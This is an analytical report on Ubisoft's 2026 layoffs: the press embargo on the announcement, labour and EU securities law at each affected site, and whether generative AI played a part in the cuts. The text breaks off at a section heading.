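The Reddit user called the embargo "not a good precedent", which suggests that nobody had done it before. Grayson was more careful, writing only that embargoes are "typically" for other kinds of news and that companies "do not often" bring layoffs to reporters themselves. That leaves room for earlier cases, but Grayson, 80 Level and IBTimes UK didn't name any.

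Ubisoft handled the press differently at other times in 2026. When it proposed voluntary departures in Paris in January, it issued a statement, which Wccftech's *Ubisoft Launches a “Voluntary” Layoff Program at Ubisoft Paris HQ* quoted and attributed to the company. In November it issued a statement under its own name about the cuts in Montreal and Quebec City, which Gematsu published at 10:59 AM Eastern. In June, however, TheSixthAxis wrote a day later that there had still been no public statement. It is not known whether reporters received the January or November statements early and under embargo.

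Other companies may have announced layoffs under embargo without anyone noticing. When every outlet keeps an embargo, readers see only several articles appearing at the same minute. The June embargo became public because Insider Gaming, which had not agreed to it, published first, and because reporters who had agreed were unhappy enough to talk to Aftermath. The account of a reporter who covers labour in the games industry supports calling the Ubisoft embargo unusual, but the evidence does not show that it was the first of its kind.

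## The case for telling staff before the public

Ubisoft does not appear to have publicly explained the embargo. The only reason on record comes from reporters, who told Aftermath that in at least one case the company justified the embargo by saying staff in Belgrade were still hearing the news. Ubisoft did not answer Aftermath's questions before the article came out. Its later statements to CTV News, BetaKit and VGC were about costs and priorities. When VGC asked about the Barcelona strike in July, a spokesperson promised "constructive dialogue with employee representatives" and did not mention the embargo.

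One remark about Belgrade is not much of a case, but the principle behind it is widely shared: workers should hear that they are losing their jobs from their employer before they hear it from anyone else. Henderson accepted this even though he refused to be bound by the embargo. Ubisoft never set out a full argument, but it could have made one along these lines:

1. Learning of your own dismissal from the news is worse than learning of it from a manager.
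2. Ubisoft could not tell staff in several time zones at the same moment.
3. Reporters would find out anyway, as soon as the first site knew.
4. A short hold therefore lets managers reach the other sites first, and lets reporters check their facts.

### Hearing it from a journalist

Grayson mostly sided with the critics, but he agreed with the first premise, writing that people "generally consider it an institutional failing" when workers learn from journalists that they have been dismissed.

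The reasons are partly practical. A manager can tell an employee whether she is losing her job, when her pay stops and what severance she will get, which an early article usually can't. Henderson, in *Dozens of Employees Laid Off at Ubisoft San Francisco Offices*, could report only that the office was losing between 50 and 100 people. A marketing worker who read that first would have learned that the cuts were large, but not whether they included her.

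Early articles can also frighten people who are keeping their jobs. Straw, in *Ubisoft Winnipeg Closed, Dozens Laid Off*, named Montreal as another studio affected, and explained only further down that staff there were changing projects, not being laid off. Montreal staff who saw only the first half, or a friend's summary of it, had reason to fear for their jobs.

It is harder to say how much the order matters to the people who lose their jobs. The two Winnipeg employees Straw quoted were sad about the studio, and one called the job "the highlight of my career", but neither complained about how the news had reached them. Ubisoft also told its Barcelona staff about the cuts itself, and people there were still furious. One of the 51 told Insider Gaming anonymously of "a pattern of constant mistreatment" and a management culture that left employees little say. According to the same article,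 Ubisoft replaced the studio's launch party for Black Flag Resynced with a small catered get-together.

The three accounts suggest that hearing from the employer first is the least staff should expect, and that it doesn't make up for much else. Three people are too few to generalize from, and as far as anyone knows, none of them learned of the cuts from an article, so their accounts can't show how much worse that would have been.

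### Nine hours between San Francisco and Belgrade

The second premise is stronger than it looks. When it is 9 AM in San Francisco, it is 6 PM in Belgrade, so the two offices' normal working hours barely overlap. If Ubisoft had told Belgrade staff at 10 AM, when it was 3 AM in Winnipeg and 1 AM in San Francisco, the North American staff could have woken up to the news. If it had waited for San Francisco to start work, many people in Belgrade would have been on their way home.

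The actual timing looks like a compromise. Straw's story about the morning meeting in Winnipeg was online by 6:07 PM Belgrade time, and the embargo lifted at 7 PM Belgrade time (10 AM in San Francisco). Ubisoft's claim that Belgrade staff were still hearing the news is therefore plausible, although some of them would have heard it very late in their working day.

A company in this position can give each site its own news in quick succession and leave the full picture until the end. Ubisoft seems to have done roughly that, with meetings in Winnipeg and San Francisco, an email about Barcelona and then a post to the whole company. This leaves less time for news to get out between announcements, but someone at the last site can still read about the first before hearing their own news.

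### Whether reporters would have heard anyway

The news would certainly have leaked if Ubisoft had told staff first. Insider Gaming got several stories on 10 June from people inside the company. The Halifax closure in January had become public similarly, when VGC obtained an email to staff, according to Windows Central's *Ubisoft just killed its Halifax studio right after it unionized* (2026).

News of job cuts can also get out through official filings, which a press office can't embargo. Hoodline's *Ubisoft Slashes 93 Jobs At San Francisco Mission Street Office* (2026), a local news article labelled "AI assisted", cites the San Francisco Chronicle as reporting that Ubisoft filed its WARN notice on a Monday, which would be two days before the announcement. The notice on LayoffTracker is better evidence, and it is dated Wednesday 10 June.

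But most of these leaks started when Ubisoft told local staff about the cuts. That is how reporters learned of the cuts in Halifax, Winnipeg and San Francisco. Similarly, Henderson's *Ubisoft Barcelona Hit With Mass Layoffs, Will Now Focus on Rainbow Six* quoted an email to employees from the executives Christophe Derennes and Charlie Guillemot. This matches Henderson's account of how his site got its stories. When a leak comes from people who have already heard the news, they need little protection from it.

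The third premise therefore supports holding the news only where a leak from one site could reach staff at another before they are told. On 10 June, the main risk of this kind was a story about Belgrade based on what someone elsewhere in the company knew. Insider Gaming had never agreed to the embargo, so the embargo could not prevent such a story.

If Ubisoft wanted Belgrade staff to hear first, the obvious precaution was to tell them before briefing any journalists. Each outlet it briefed meant that at least one more person outside the company knew about the closure before some of the studio's employees did.

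A defender of Ubisoft could reply that the Winnipeg story was already out and reporters were about to start calling, so the press office might have preferred to give them the whole story under embargo rather than refuse to comment while they pieced it together. That would be a decent reason only if Ubisoft approached reporters after Straw published, which nobody has established. The defender could also partly explain why Ubisoft told reporters only that it would announce something soon. Mentioning layoffs to someone who hasn't yet promised anything risks causing the early story the press office is trying to prevent.

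### Time to check the facts

Reporters did need to check facts that day. Destructoid repeated Straw's mistaken early figure for Winnipeg even in its follow-up article about Belgrade, and 80 Level counted the Rainbow Six Siege team among the people Ubisoft had let go.

The embargo would have done little about any of this. Straw relied on his own sources, Destructoid on Insider Gaming's reporting, and Palumbo on Les Echos. Ubisoft disputed Palumbo's report of layoffs in Montreal, and it did not need an embargo to make its corrections about Winnipeg and Montreal.

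Ubisoft could have helped more by answering reporters' questions. It had not replied to Straw when he reported the Belgrade closure. Henderson asked about Barcelona and San Francisco, and neither of his articles includes a reply. Ubisoft did tell Insider Gaming that day that the information was under embargo.

### Telling staff first and the press afterwards

Ubisoft appears to have announced layoffs without an embargo before. In August 2024 it cut 45 jobs in San Francisco and at Red Storm Entertainment, its studio in Cary, North Carolina. Teams at both sites learned of the cuts on a Thursday, and a spokesperson confirmed them to the games site IGN on the Friday, according to TipRanks' *Ubisoft tells IGN it laid off 45 workers in U.S. offices*. The statement gave the number of cuts and said the workers would get severance and help finding new jobs. Everyone affected had already heard by then,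 so Ubisoft had no need to withhold the news.

That case was easier because the two sites are in one country and three hours apart, while the June cuts covered at least five places in four countries. Waiting a full day in June would have led to a day of partial stories, with people in Montreal and elsewhere guessing what came next.

Ubisoft could have told staff first without waiting a full day to tell the public. It could have posted its message to all staff when the last meeting ended and sent the same text to every reporter a minute later. Reporters would have lost the short time they had to prepare, and some articles would have appeared half an hour after others, but no journalist would have had to keep the closure from the people it affected. The announcement could also have waited if the meetings overran, whereas 1 PM was a fixed time.

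More of the news would leak with every hour Ubisoft waited to tell the public, as the company might object, but the embargo did not stop the leaks either.

### Who had heard on 10 June

How good a reason reporters had to wait depends on who already knew.

If everyone losing their job has been told, the principle of telling staff first gives reporters no reason to wait. Colleagues who are keeping their jobs might still prefer to read the company's message before the press coverage, but that is a weak reason to delay news that is already on LinkedIn.

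A reporter has a good reason to hold news about a site until managers have told the staff there, but that isn't a reason to hold news about other sites. Ubisoft's embargo covered the whole announcement, including the Winnipeg closure, which staff there already knew about.

If no staff have been told about the cuts, the company should not be briefing journalists at all. A reporter who finds out another way has to consider how long staff would otherwise go without knowing. An hour's delay would do them almost no harm. If the delay would last several weeks, Grayson's argument for warning people early would be hard to rebut, and the law requires notice for much the same reason.

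The evidence from 10 June differs from place to place:

| Place | How staff heard | What the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | Morning meeting with management, before the first story (Straw) | Staff had heard |
| Belgrade | Still hearing the news when Ubisoft spoke to at least one reporter (Aftermath) | Some staff had not heard |
| Barcelona | Internal email about a proposal affecting 51 people (Henderson) | Staff had heard of the proposal, but perhaps not who would go |
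| San Francisco | Staff meeting the same day, time unknown (Henderson) | Unclear |
| Cary | WARN notice dated 10 June, no account of a meeting (LayoffTracker) | Unclear |
| Other publishing offices | No account beyond the message to all staff (Henderson) | Unclear |

The Cary notice covers 17 people, whose jobs were to end on 10 August, the same date as in San Francisco. If those jobs belong to the June round, as the matching dates suggest, the number of the 380 job cuts with no known location falls from 71 to about 54. The two American notices together cover 110 people, slightly more than the 100 that Eurofound lists for the United States.

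The evidence for Belgrade is Ubisoft's own explanation, as relayed by reporters. It seems to conflict with Henderson's statement that the affected teams knew before each of his site's stories appeared, and with Straw's report that all employees there "have been let go". These accounts could all be true if managers told people in groups, or if Straw's story, which doesn't show what time it was published, went up after they had finished. Henderson also allowed for a few exceptions. Vreme, which reported on the closure the next day, didn't describe how or when the staff found out.

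Barcelona doesn't fit neatly into any of the three situations. Because the cuts there were still a proposal, Ubisoft may not have been able to tell each of the 51 people that they would lose their jobs, but it could tell the studio about the proposal before the press did. The email shows that it told staff, but without a clock time it is impossible to say whether every outlet published afterwards.

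The San Francisco office is the most awkward case for Ubisoft. The embargo lifted at 10 AM there, and at 10:08 Kotaku was reporting cuts across the global publishing division. If the staff meeting started after that, people in the office could have read that their division was losing jobs before a manager told them. Kotaku didn't name the office, which limits the harm. But Ubisoft was cutting 93 jobs there, almost as many as in Belgrade, and the embargo may have lifted too early for San Francisco even if it gave managers in Belgrade enough time to tell staff first.

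The day therefore fits the second situation best, mainly because of Belgrade. A reporter told that people there were still hearing the news had good reason not to report the closure until 1 PM, even without promising anything. Ubisoft had less excuse, because it chose to brief reporters before its managers had finished telling staff.

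## What the law required Ubisoft to tell workers and investors

Critics thought reporters should not have held the news for Ubisoft, and the best defence of the embargo was that staff should hear first. Both arguments assume that Ubisoft could choose when to announce the cuts. The embargo would look worse if the law had required the company to publish at once, and more excusable if it had required the company to keep quiet until a certain hour.

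Employment law at each site determined whom Ubisoft had to warn before cutting jobs, and how early. Ubisoft's shares trade in Paris, so it was also subject to the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which governs what listed companies must publish and whom they may tell in private. Nobody appears to have publicly accused Ubisoft of breaking either kind of law in June.

Employment law required Ubisoft to tell workers and various officials about the cuts. It neither required nor prohibited telling the press, so the embargo was Ubisoft's choice under that law, although the law did affect what the company could safely say.

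### Winnipeg

Manitoba's Employment Standards Code, as published by the Government of Manitoba (2020), requires employers that end the jobs of 50 or more people within four weeks to give the provincial labour minister written notice before the first job ends. The minimum notice is ten weeks for 50 to 100 people, 14 weeks for 101 to 299, and 18 weeks for 300 or more. The Government of Manitoba's *Termination of Employment*, a fact sheet dated January 2025, gives the same periods, and the government still listed them in April 2026.

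Winnipeg had about 65 staff, which put it in the ten-week group. The rule counts only people entitled to notice, which excludes anyone hired in the previous 30 days. At least 16 of the staff would have had to be that new for the count to fall below 50.

The group rule entitles everyone to ten weeks' notice, which from 10 June would run to 19 August. Without it, notice in Manitoba depends on length of service, and someone with between five and ten years gets six weeks. The studio was less than ten years old, so few people there can have been entitled to more than that. An employer may pay wages for the notice period instead of having people work it, so Ubisoft could lawfully have sent the whole studio home after the morning meeting with ten weeks' pay.

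It is less clear when Ubisoft had to tell the minister. The Code lets an employer pay workers instead of giving them notice, but the section on notifying the minister has no such option. The minister can, however, waive the requirement. On a plain reading, if the jobs formally ended on 10 June, Ubisoft should have written to the minister by 1 April. It would also have had to give staff a copy of the notice or post one in the studio immediately, so they would have known ten weeks ahead. Since they seem to have found out in June, either their jobs formally ended later in the summer or the minister waived the notice. Nobody has published the formal end date.

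### Belgrade

Serbia is outside the EU but also has special rules for collective redundancies. An employer that makes enough people redundant within 30 days must adopt a redundancy programme, a formal plan for the dismissals. The threshold depends on the employer's size and starts at ten employees, according to the law firm Kinstellar's *Restructuring a Cross Border Workforce*. For a company with 100 to 300 staff, the Serbian Labour Law sets it at 10%. Ubisoft dismissed all of its roughly 100 people in Belgrade, far more than either threshold.

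Before adopting a redundancy programme, the employer must send a proposal to the National Employment Service, Serbia's state job agency, according to Zunic Law's *Technological Redundancy in Serbia*. Kinstellar gives the last steps as amending the internal rulebook that lists the employer's jobs, displaying the change for eight days, paying severance and then issuing each person's dismissal.

Ubisoft could not have started and finished this procedure on 10 June. If it had started weeks earlier, a state agency knew about the cuts before most of the staff did. If it had not, the dismissals had been decided but not formally completed when Straw reported that employees "have been let go". Ubisoft may also have offered employees money to agree to end their contracts, which is a different procedure. The reports from Belgrade don't show which of these happened.

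Serbia is also bound by the European Social Charter's article on informing and consulting workers in collective redundancies, according to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that oversees the charter. But the article places duties on the Serbian state, so a Belgrade programmer could not simply have sued Ubisoft under it.

### Barcelona

The Spanish rules come from EU Directive 98/59/EC on collective redundancies. An employer contemplating collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives "in good time", with a view to reaching an agreement. The talks must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to help workers who still lose their jobs. The employer must also give the representatives written details of its reasons, the number of people affected and the criteria for choosing them.

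Article 51 of Spain's Workers' Statute sets the thresholds, counting dismissals over 90 days:

- fewer than 100 workers: 10 dismissals
- 100 to 299 workers: 10% of the workforce
- 300 or more workers: 30 dismissals

The 51 people at risk were 28% of the studio, according to Insider Gaming, which implies a workforce of about 182. The 10% threshold would then be 19 dismissals, and Ubisoft proposed nearly three times as many. The threshold could not exceed 30 even if the same legal employer had many more workers elsewhere in Spain, so 51 dismissals would be above it even if the estimate of 182 is wrong.

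Ubisoft therefore had to consult before it dismissed anyone in Barcelona. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Junk v Kühnel* (2005) that an employer may not give notice of dismissal until the consultation has ended. If the employer skipped the consultation, Spanish courts can declare a collective dismissal void, and the workers then get their jobs back with the pay they missed.

This explains much of the cautious language in June. If Ubisoft had announced that 51 people in Barcelona would lose their jobs, a union could have quoted the announcement in court as proof that the talks were a sham. "Proposed restructuring" and "could be impacted" avoid that problem. In January, Ubisoft (2026) had similarly added a footnote making its plans for further restructuring subject to prior information or consultation with employee representatives "as applicable". Reports of 380 job losses, rather than "up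 to 380", left out a qualification that Ubisoft had a legal reason to include.

The Spanish timetable also helps resolve the conflicting reports from July. Workers first get up to seven days to choose their negotiators, or 15 if a workplace has no elected representatives. For a company of this size, consultation can then last up to 30 days. If Ubisoft started the process on 10 June, the talks could have run until 17 or 25 July. Players' *Ubisoft Announces Restructuring; Around 380 Employees Could Be Affected* says the company had begun consultations but gives no date. This timetable fits VGC's account of a strike during negotiations and is another reason to doubt WN Hub's report that all 51 had already gone.

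### San Francisco

The US federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs and closures, and California has a stricter version. The California Employment Development Department's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)* compares the two. California's law covers any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days at a workplace that employs, or has employed in the past year, at least 75 people. The federal law covers a layoff of 50 to 499 people only if it affects at least a third of the site's full-time staff.

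Ubisoft was cutting 93 jobs at its Mission Street office, so the California rule almost certainly applied. The federal rule would also have applied if the office had no more than about 280 full-time staff.

The notice on LayoffTracker is dated 10 June and gives 10 August as the effective date of the layoffs. That is 61 days later, one more than the law requires.

The one-day margin was small because the 60 days run from when workers receive the notice. A worker whose letter arrived on 12 June would have had only 59 days. An announcement at a meeting doesn't count, since the notice must be in writing and reach each employee by a method such as first-class mail or personal delivery. With layoffs set for 10 August, Ubisoft therefore had to get written notices to its San Francisco staff by 11 June. It could have held the news back for another week only by choosing a later layoff date.

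An employer that gives too little notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, and California can add a civil penalty of $500 a day. Since the start of 2026, an employer giving notice in California must also describe the help available to workers and say whether it will arrange that help through the local workforce board. The change did not affect which layoffs require notice, according to Weintraub's *New Cal-WARN Act Notice Requirements*.

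Copies of the WARN notice go to the state, the local workforce board and the head of the local government. None of them had agreed to Ubisoft's embargo, and the state publishes WARN reports, so the San Francisco cuts were going to become public regardless of what the games press did.

Ubisoft's notice for the 17 jobs in Cary is harder to explain, because 17 layoffs alone are too few to trigger the federal act. But the act can add together separate layoffs at one site within 90 days, and Ubisoft had made the much larger Red Storm cuts there earlier in the year. Ubisoft may also have sent the notice as a precaution.

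### What a listed company has to publish

Investor law could have limited Ubisoft's choice much more, but only if the cuts were inside information. Article 7 of the Market Abuse Regulation defines this as precise, non-public information that concerns a company or its securities and would be likely to significantly affect their price if it became public. Information meets the price condition if a reasonable investor would be likely to use it in making investment decisions.

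A company must publish inside information about itself as soon as possible, in a way that gives all investors fast access to it. A briefing for a few games sites would not be enough. The company may delay publication if it meets three conditions. The EU changed one of them just before Ubisoft's announcement, in amendments that took effect on 5 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR*. The company must still have a legitimate interest in waiting and be able to keep the information confidential, as Chambers' *ESMA consults on revised MAR Guidelines ahead of Listing Act disclosure reforms* notes. The third condition used to be that the delay was not likely to mislead the public. Now the withheld information must not contrast with what the company last said publicly on the subject.

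The amendments also change the rules for decisions that a company reaches in stages. Before 5 June, an intermediate step could itself be inside information that the company had to publish or formally delay publishing. Now the company has to publish only the final event, as long as it keeps the earlier steps confidential. If it can't, it must disclose the information as soon as possible, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms*.

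A list of what counts as a final event was not yet in force on 10 June. The European Commission had adopted it in April, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026), but the EU published it only on 16 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). It took effect three days later. Guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, were not due until the last quarter of the year. In the meantime, Cuatrecasas' *EU Listing Act* advised companies to apply the amended rules themselves and keep careful records of their reasoning.

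Ubisoft's lawyers could still consult the list for some idea of how regulators think. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) includes "major corporate reorganisations", which a company should disclose as soon as possible after its governing body takes the final decision. If the board has delegated that power to the chief executive, his decision counts. The list has no entry for layoffs or site closures, and a company still has to apply the price test in each case to determine whether a listed event is inside information.

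### Whether the June cuts were inside information

The 380 jobs were about 2.3% of Ubisoft's workforce. The first argument for treating the cuts as inside information is that they were specific. In January, Ubisoft had told investors only that it would close "several studios", but by 10 June it had decided which ones and knew the maximum number of jobs it would cut.

Investors could also have inferred something about future games from the cuts, which the internal message linked to a lower level of activity after reviews of the company's portfolio. They might reasonably have guessed that some games were late or in trouble, which would matter far more to the share price than the wages of two support studios. In July, Ubisoft said that some major titles would slip to 2028 and 2029, as Marchandon reported for Reuters. But nobody outside the company knows whether it had settled those delays by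 10 June, and they would have been separate information in any case.

The counterargument is that investors already knew the important part. In the same January release, Ubisoft announced that it had cancelled six games and delayed seven. It also set a target to cut its fixed cost base, its measure of recurring costs, by another €200 million over two years, to about €1.25 billion by March 2028. The June cuts were a way of reaching that target and did not change it.

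If each job costs Ubisoft €80,000 a year, which is an assumption and not a company figure, cutting 380 jobs would save about €30 million a year. That would be about 15% of the €200 million in savings and 2% of a fixed cost base of some €1.45 billion. Investors had already heard about the full €200 million, so in June they mainly learned where some of it would come from.

Ubisoft's January release lists the closure of the Halifax and Stockholm studios among steps the company had "already taken", so it does not seem to have treated each closure as urgent market news. No regulated release about the June cuts has come to light. Ubisoft presumably decided that the cuts were not inside information, although the company's own view doesn't settle whether they were.

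They probably were not. Closing two support studios five months after promising to close several is roughly what investors should have expected. The answer might be different for a first announcement of a large restructuring, or for cuts that went well beyond the plan.

Even if the cuts were inside information, Ubisoft could still have had grounds to delay announcing them. Managers had a legitimate interest in speaking to staff first. The closures also didn't contrast with the company's latest announcement on the subject, the January plan. Only the latest announcement counts for this comparison, so Ubisoft's 2022 promise to expand the Winnipeg studio, which Lefebvre recalled, doesn't matter here.

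Ubisoft would have struggled to show that it had kept the information confidential, because Insider Gaming had reported the Winnipeg closure well before the embargo lifted and Ubisoft Canada had already confirmed part of the news. If confidentiality was lost, the company would have had to publish the inside information officially as soon as possible, regardless of its 1 PM embargo with reporters. Ubisoft could argue that the early story covered only Winnipeg and did not reveal the whole plan, and that the 65 job losses there were even less likely than the full 380 to affect the share price.

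### The share price

Ubisoft's shares barely moved the day after the announcement. At about 12:10 PM in Paris on 11 June, they stood at €4.86, up 0.7%, according to ABC Bourse. The top of the same page shows €4.759, down 1.43%, with no time given. Both prices imply a previous close of about €4.83, so they are probably from the same day, with the stock seemingly going from a small gain to a small loss.

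Changes of that size are ordinary for a company whose shares had lost about a quarter of their value since January. By contrast, ABC Bourse reported in a 21 May headline that the stock tumbled after Ubisoft gave a disappointing outlook.

The small share price reaction supports the view that the cuts were not inside information, but it can't prove it. The legal test is what a company could have expected before the news came out. The price might also have barely moved because investors welcomed the savings but worried about the games. ABC Bourse carried a story on 10 June that more layoffs were reportedly coming at Ubisoft, and if it appeared during trading, the €4.83 closing price could already have reflected the news.

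### The 7 PM release

The embargo lifted at 1 PM Eastern, or 7 PM in Paris, after trading there had ended for the day. Investors had all night to read about the cuts before the exchange reopened. Listed companies commonly release important news after trading closes so that everyone has time to read it, though the timing can also look like an attempt to protect the share price.

Ubisoft usually publishes news for investors just after the market closes. It released the January plan at 5:45 PM Paris time and its annual results at 5:40 PM on 20 May (Ubisoft, 2026). The routine share count in Ubisoft's *Information sur les droits de vote et les actions* (2026) also appeared at 5:40 PM. If the company had been thinking only of the market, it could have released the June news more than an hour earlier.

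The 7 PM timing does not establish a motive, because other explanations fit it at least as well, such as the difficulty of telling staff in Belgrade and San Francisco on the same day.

### Telling journalists in advance

The Market Abuse Regulation did not stop Ubisoft from briefing anyone about the job cuts unless the cuts were inside information, in which case the embargo itself would be a legal problem.

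Article 10 of the regulation forbids disclosing inside information to anyone else, except in the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties. In *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), the Court of Justice held that an earlier version of this exception covered only disclosures strictly necessary for the work. A company has to tell its lawyers about a restructuring to carry it out, but it would find it harder to show that it had to tell games reporters an hour or so before everyone else.

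Under Article 17(8), a company that deliberately gives inside information to an outsider in the course of its work must publish it at the same time, unless the recipient owes a duty of confidentiality under the law or a contract. A signed embargo agreement might create such a duty. An emailed "yes, we'll hold it" is less certain to do so. It commits the reporter only to a publication time and may not stop her from calling a union for comment.

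Article 21 gives journalism some protection by requiring authorities to take press freedom into account when someone discloses information for journalistic purposes. The company still has its own duty to publish, and reporters still can't trade on inside information. Working for an American site would be no defence, because the regulation covers conduct anywhere that concerns securities traded in the EU.

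This makes Ubisoft's vague approach to reporters riskier than it looks. Before a bank tests investors' interest in an unannounced deal, Article 11 requires it to ask whether they agree to receive inside information and to warn them that they may not trade on it. The procedure doesn't cover journalists, but the reason for it applies to them too, because anyone who receives inside information takes on legal restrictions. A reporter who agreed to hold "something" under embargo, without knowing what it was, had no chance to refuse those restrictions.

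## Whether AI caused the Ubisoft cuts

Ubisoft told its staff that the June cuts would simplify the company, lower its costs and match its teams to fewer games. Its accounts support this explanation, and would explain cuts of this size even if the company had no interest in AI. But Ubisoft was also investing more in generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, code or behaviour in response to instructions) while it closed studios, so AI may still have played some part.

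### Lower costs and fewer games

Ubisoft's sales fell 21.8% to €1,395.7 million in the year to March 2026, according to results it published three weeks before the cuts. It made an operating loss of €1,322.3 million, compared with €196.5 million a year earlier. It had few new games to sell, and older titles brought in 84% of net bookings, the company's preferred measure of sales.

Much of the loss came from cancelled and delayed games. After reviewing everything it had in development over the winter, Ubisoft announced in January that it had cancelled six games, including a remake of Prince of Persia: The Sands of Time, and delayed seven others. It expected these decisions to add about €650 million to the year's loss, mostly by reducing the recorded value of work it had already paid for. By May, seven games were cancelled and six delayed, so Ubisoft had apparently cancelled one of the delayed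 games.

Cancelled games can leave support studios short of work. It is plausible but undocumented that this happened at Belgrade and Winnipeg, because Ubisoft has not said which of the seven cancelled games, if any, they had been working on. Belgrade's work on Black Flag Resynced must also have been nearly over by June, because the game was a month from release.

In January, Ubisoft blamed its troubles on more selective buyers of big-budget games, growing competition among shooters and the rising cost of making games. Its chief executive, Yves Guillemot, repeated some of this in a February interview with Variety. He listed his priorities as the transformation, "long-term financial sustainability" and the quality of the games, according to VGC's *Ubisoft's CEO breaks silence*.

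Ubisoft had also promised investors that it would reduce its fixed cost base (its recurring costs) to €1.25 billion by March 2028. These costs were about €1.435 billion in the year to March 2026, down from €1.75 billion three years earlier, which leaves about €185 million to save. They include cash spending on research and development, which covers developers' pay, so closing a studio brings the company closer to its target.

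Ubisoft has not published how much the June cuts will save. For illustration, this report assumes that each job costs the company between €60,000 and €100,000 a year, including payroll taxes and office space, though a job in San Francisco surely costs more than one in Belgrade.

380 jobs × €60,000 = €22.8 million a year

380 jobs × €100,000 = €38 million a year

The cuts would then save roughly €23 million to €38 million a year, or 12% to 21% of the remaining €185 million. Severance pay would use up some of the savings at first.

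Under the same assumption, Ubisoft would have to cut between about 1,850 and 3,080 jobs to save the whole €185 million through job cuts. It can also save money in other ways, such as giving up offices, but the savings target alone could explain cuts several times larger than June's.

One objection is that Ubisoft was not about to run out of money. It had €1.345 billion in cash at the end of March, after a deal with the Chinese technology company Tencent brought in €1.16 billion, and Guillemot called its liquidity "comfortable". But the company expected to use up to €500 million in the following year and had debts to repay. By the end of September its cash had fallen to €1.03 billion, according to an automated summary of Ubisoft's November half-year results. Ubisoft therefore needed to save money but had some choice about when and where to cut.

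### The January reorganisation

The "simpler" company in the June message was the structure Ubisoft had described in January. Ubisoft divided its games among five "Creative Houses", business units that each develop and market their own games and are responsible for their own profits. The largest, Vantage Studios, handles Assassin's Creed, Far Cry and Rainbow Six. The others cover shooters, long-running online games, fantasy and story games, and family games. A "Creative Network" of studios works for the houses project by project, while "Core Services" provides shared functions such as game engines, testing and IT. The new structure was due to start in early April, two months before the cuts. By November Ubisoft had reduced the five houses to four, according to Kleffmann.

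This plan explains the publishing cuts fairly well, because a global publishing organisation has less to do once each house runs its own marketing and sales. Ubisoft said in June that it was changing how its publishing teams "are structured and deployed", and the San Francisco office housed marketing and IT teams, according to Engadget.

Barcelona fits too, because its proposed new focus, Rainbow Six, is a Vantage series. Charlie Guillemot, who co-signed the email to the studio's staff, runs Vantage and is the chief executive's son, as PC Gamer noted. The proposal therefore looks like Vantage deciding how many people it wanted on one of its series.

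Winnipeg is harder to explain, because a company with fewer games still needs the engines the studio worked on. Ubisoft may need fewer people to adapt them to each new project, or it may have wanted its engine programmers in fewer places. Ubisoft did not explain why it chose Winnipeg.

### Teammates and Motherbrain

In its January plan, Ubisoft also promised "accelerated investments behind player-facing Generative AI", meaning AI that people encounter while playing. The main project is Teammates, an experimental first-person shooter revealed in late 2025. The player gives spoken orders to two robot companions, which respond in real time and adapt to the situation, according to Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026). Companions in ordinary shooters usually obey a few preset commands.

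Teammates grew out of Project NEO NPC, an earlier Ubisoft prototype. NPCs, or non-player characters, are characters the computer controls. NEO NPC used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to let them hold conversations, but the world around them stayed static, as Gamereactor explained when Teammates was announced. Teammates put these characters into a game where they could also act.

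In May, Ubisoft said it was increasing its investment in Teammates. It also reported "tangible progress" on AI that could help its teams cope with the complexity of making games. One example it gave was smarter bots that support its quality control staff.

On 19 November, Ubisoft turned the team behind Teammates into a subsidiary called Motherbrain. The subsidiary is working on NPCs that remember things and on "AI game masters" that manage large game worlds, according to GamesRadar+'s *Down 1,100 staff in 6 months, Ubisoft dumps its money*. Ubisoft also wants Motherbrain to serve developers outside the company.

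One could argue from this evidence that AI caused the cuts. Ubisoft announced more AI spending in the same document as its plan to close studios. It told investors that AI tools would make teams more efficient. Its workforce shrank by about 1,200 in the year to March 2026, then by nearly as many in only six months. It expects to release far more games in the two years from April 2027, with fewer employees and a lower cost target.

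The timing is the weakest part of this case. Ubisoft releases most of its big news in a few investor announcements a year, so AI projects and job cuts will often appear on the same day whether or not they are connected. Motherbrain came five months after the June cuts, too late to have caused them. It was an existing team with a new legal form, so the change doesn't show how much new money it received.

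The kind of AI also matters. GamesRadar+'s *As other devs commit to AI as a development tool* noted that in January, other big publishers were mostly presenting AI as a tool for making games, while Ubisoft was promoting AI inside the games themselves. A companion that understands speech is a new feature that Ubisoft needs developers to build. If such companions became common, studios might eventually need fewer people to write and record dialogue, but no report describes the June cuts as falling on writers or voice directors.

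### What Guillemot and the unions said

Variety asked Guillemot about AI and jobs in the February interview, and *Ubisoft Has Deployed Their “Teammates” Generative AI Project To Their Developers* (Parreno, 2026) reprinted his answer. Guillemot said Ubisoft had already made the Teammates technology available to its teams, which were deciding how to use it. He called technology and creativity "complementary" and described AI as "a tool to support and amplify talent".

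Guillemot's answer doesn't rule out job cuts, because a tool that amplifies talent might let a team make a better game or let a smaller team make the same one. Parreno observed that the publishers Take-Two and EA had gone further by promising that their generative AI programmes would not lead to layoffs of creative staff, which Guillemot did not promise in the quoted answer.

The unions mostly blamed management. Five French unions called a strike for 10 to 12 February over the January plan, and their joint statement condemned Ubisoft's "catastrophic management", according to Aftermath. One of the five, the video game workers' union STJV, called another strike across the French industry for 25 June. STJV's *Summer Greve Fest* (2026) named poor project management, a failure to keep skilled staff and hostility to unions as causes of the crisis. It described AI as "lurking in the shadows" and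 listed it with outsourcing as a threat to jobs and working conditions in the industry, but did not say that AI had caused the cuts at Ubisoft.

The union STJV is suing Amplitude Studios, another French developer, for trying to introduce AI without proper negotiation. STJV says Amplitude's management had drafted a charter that would give every employee access to AI under very loose rules. A union willing to sue over AI would probably have spoken up if it had evidence that AI was replacing people at Ubisoft. However, STJV organises workers in France, and the known June cuts were elsewhere.

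The Barcelona strikers, who were closer to the events, reportedly made demands about the layoffs, the studio's next project, remote work and pay, but not AI. They might not have known whether managers had AI in mind, but they would probably have noticed if AI had already taken over part of their work.

### Three ways AI could have led to the cuts

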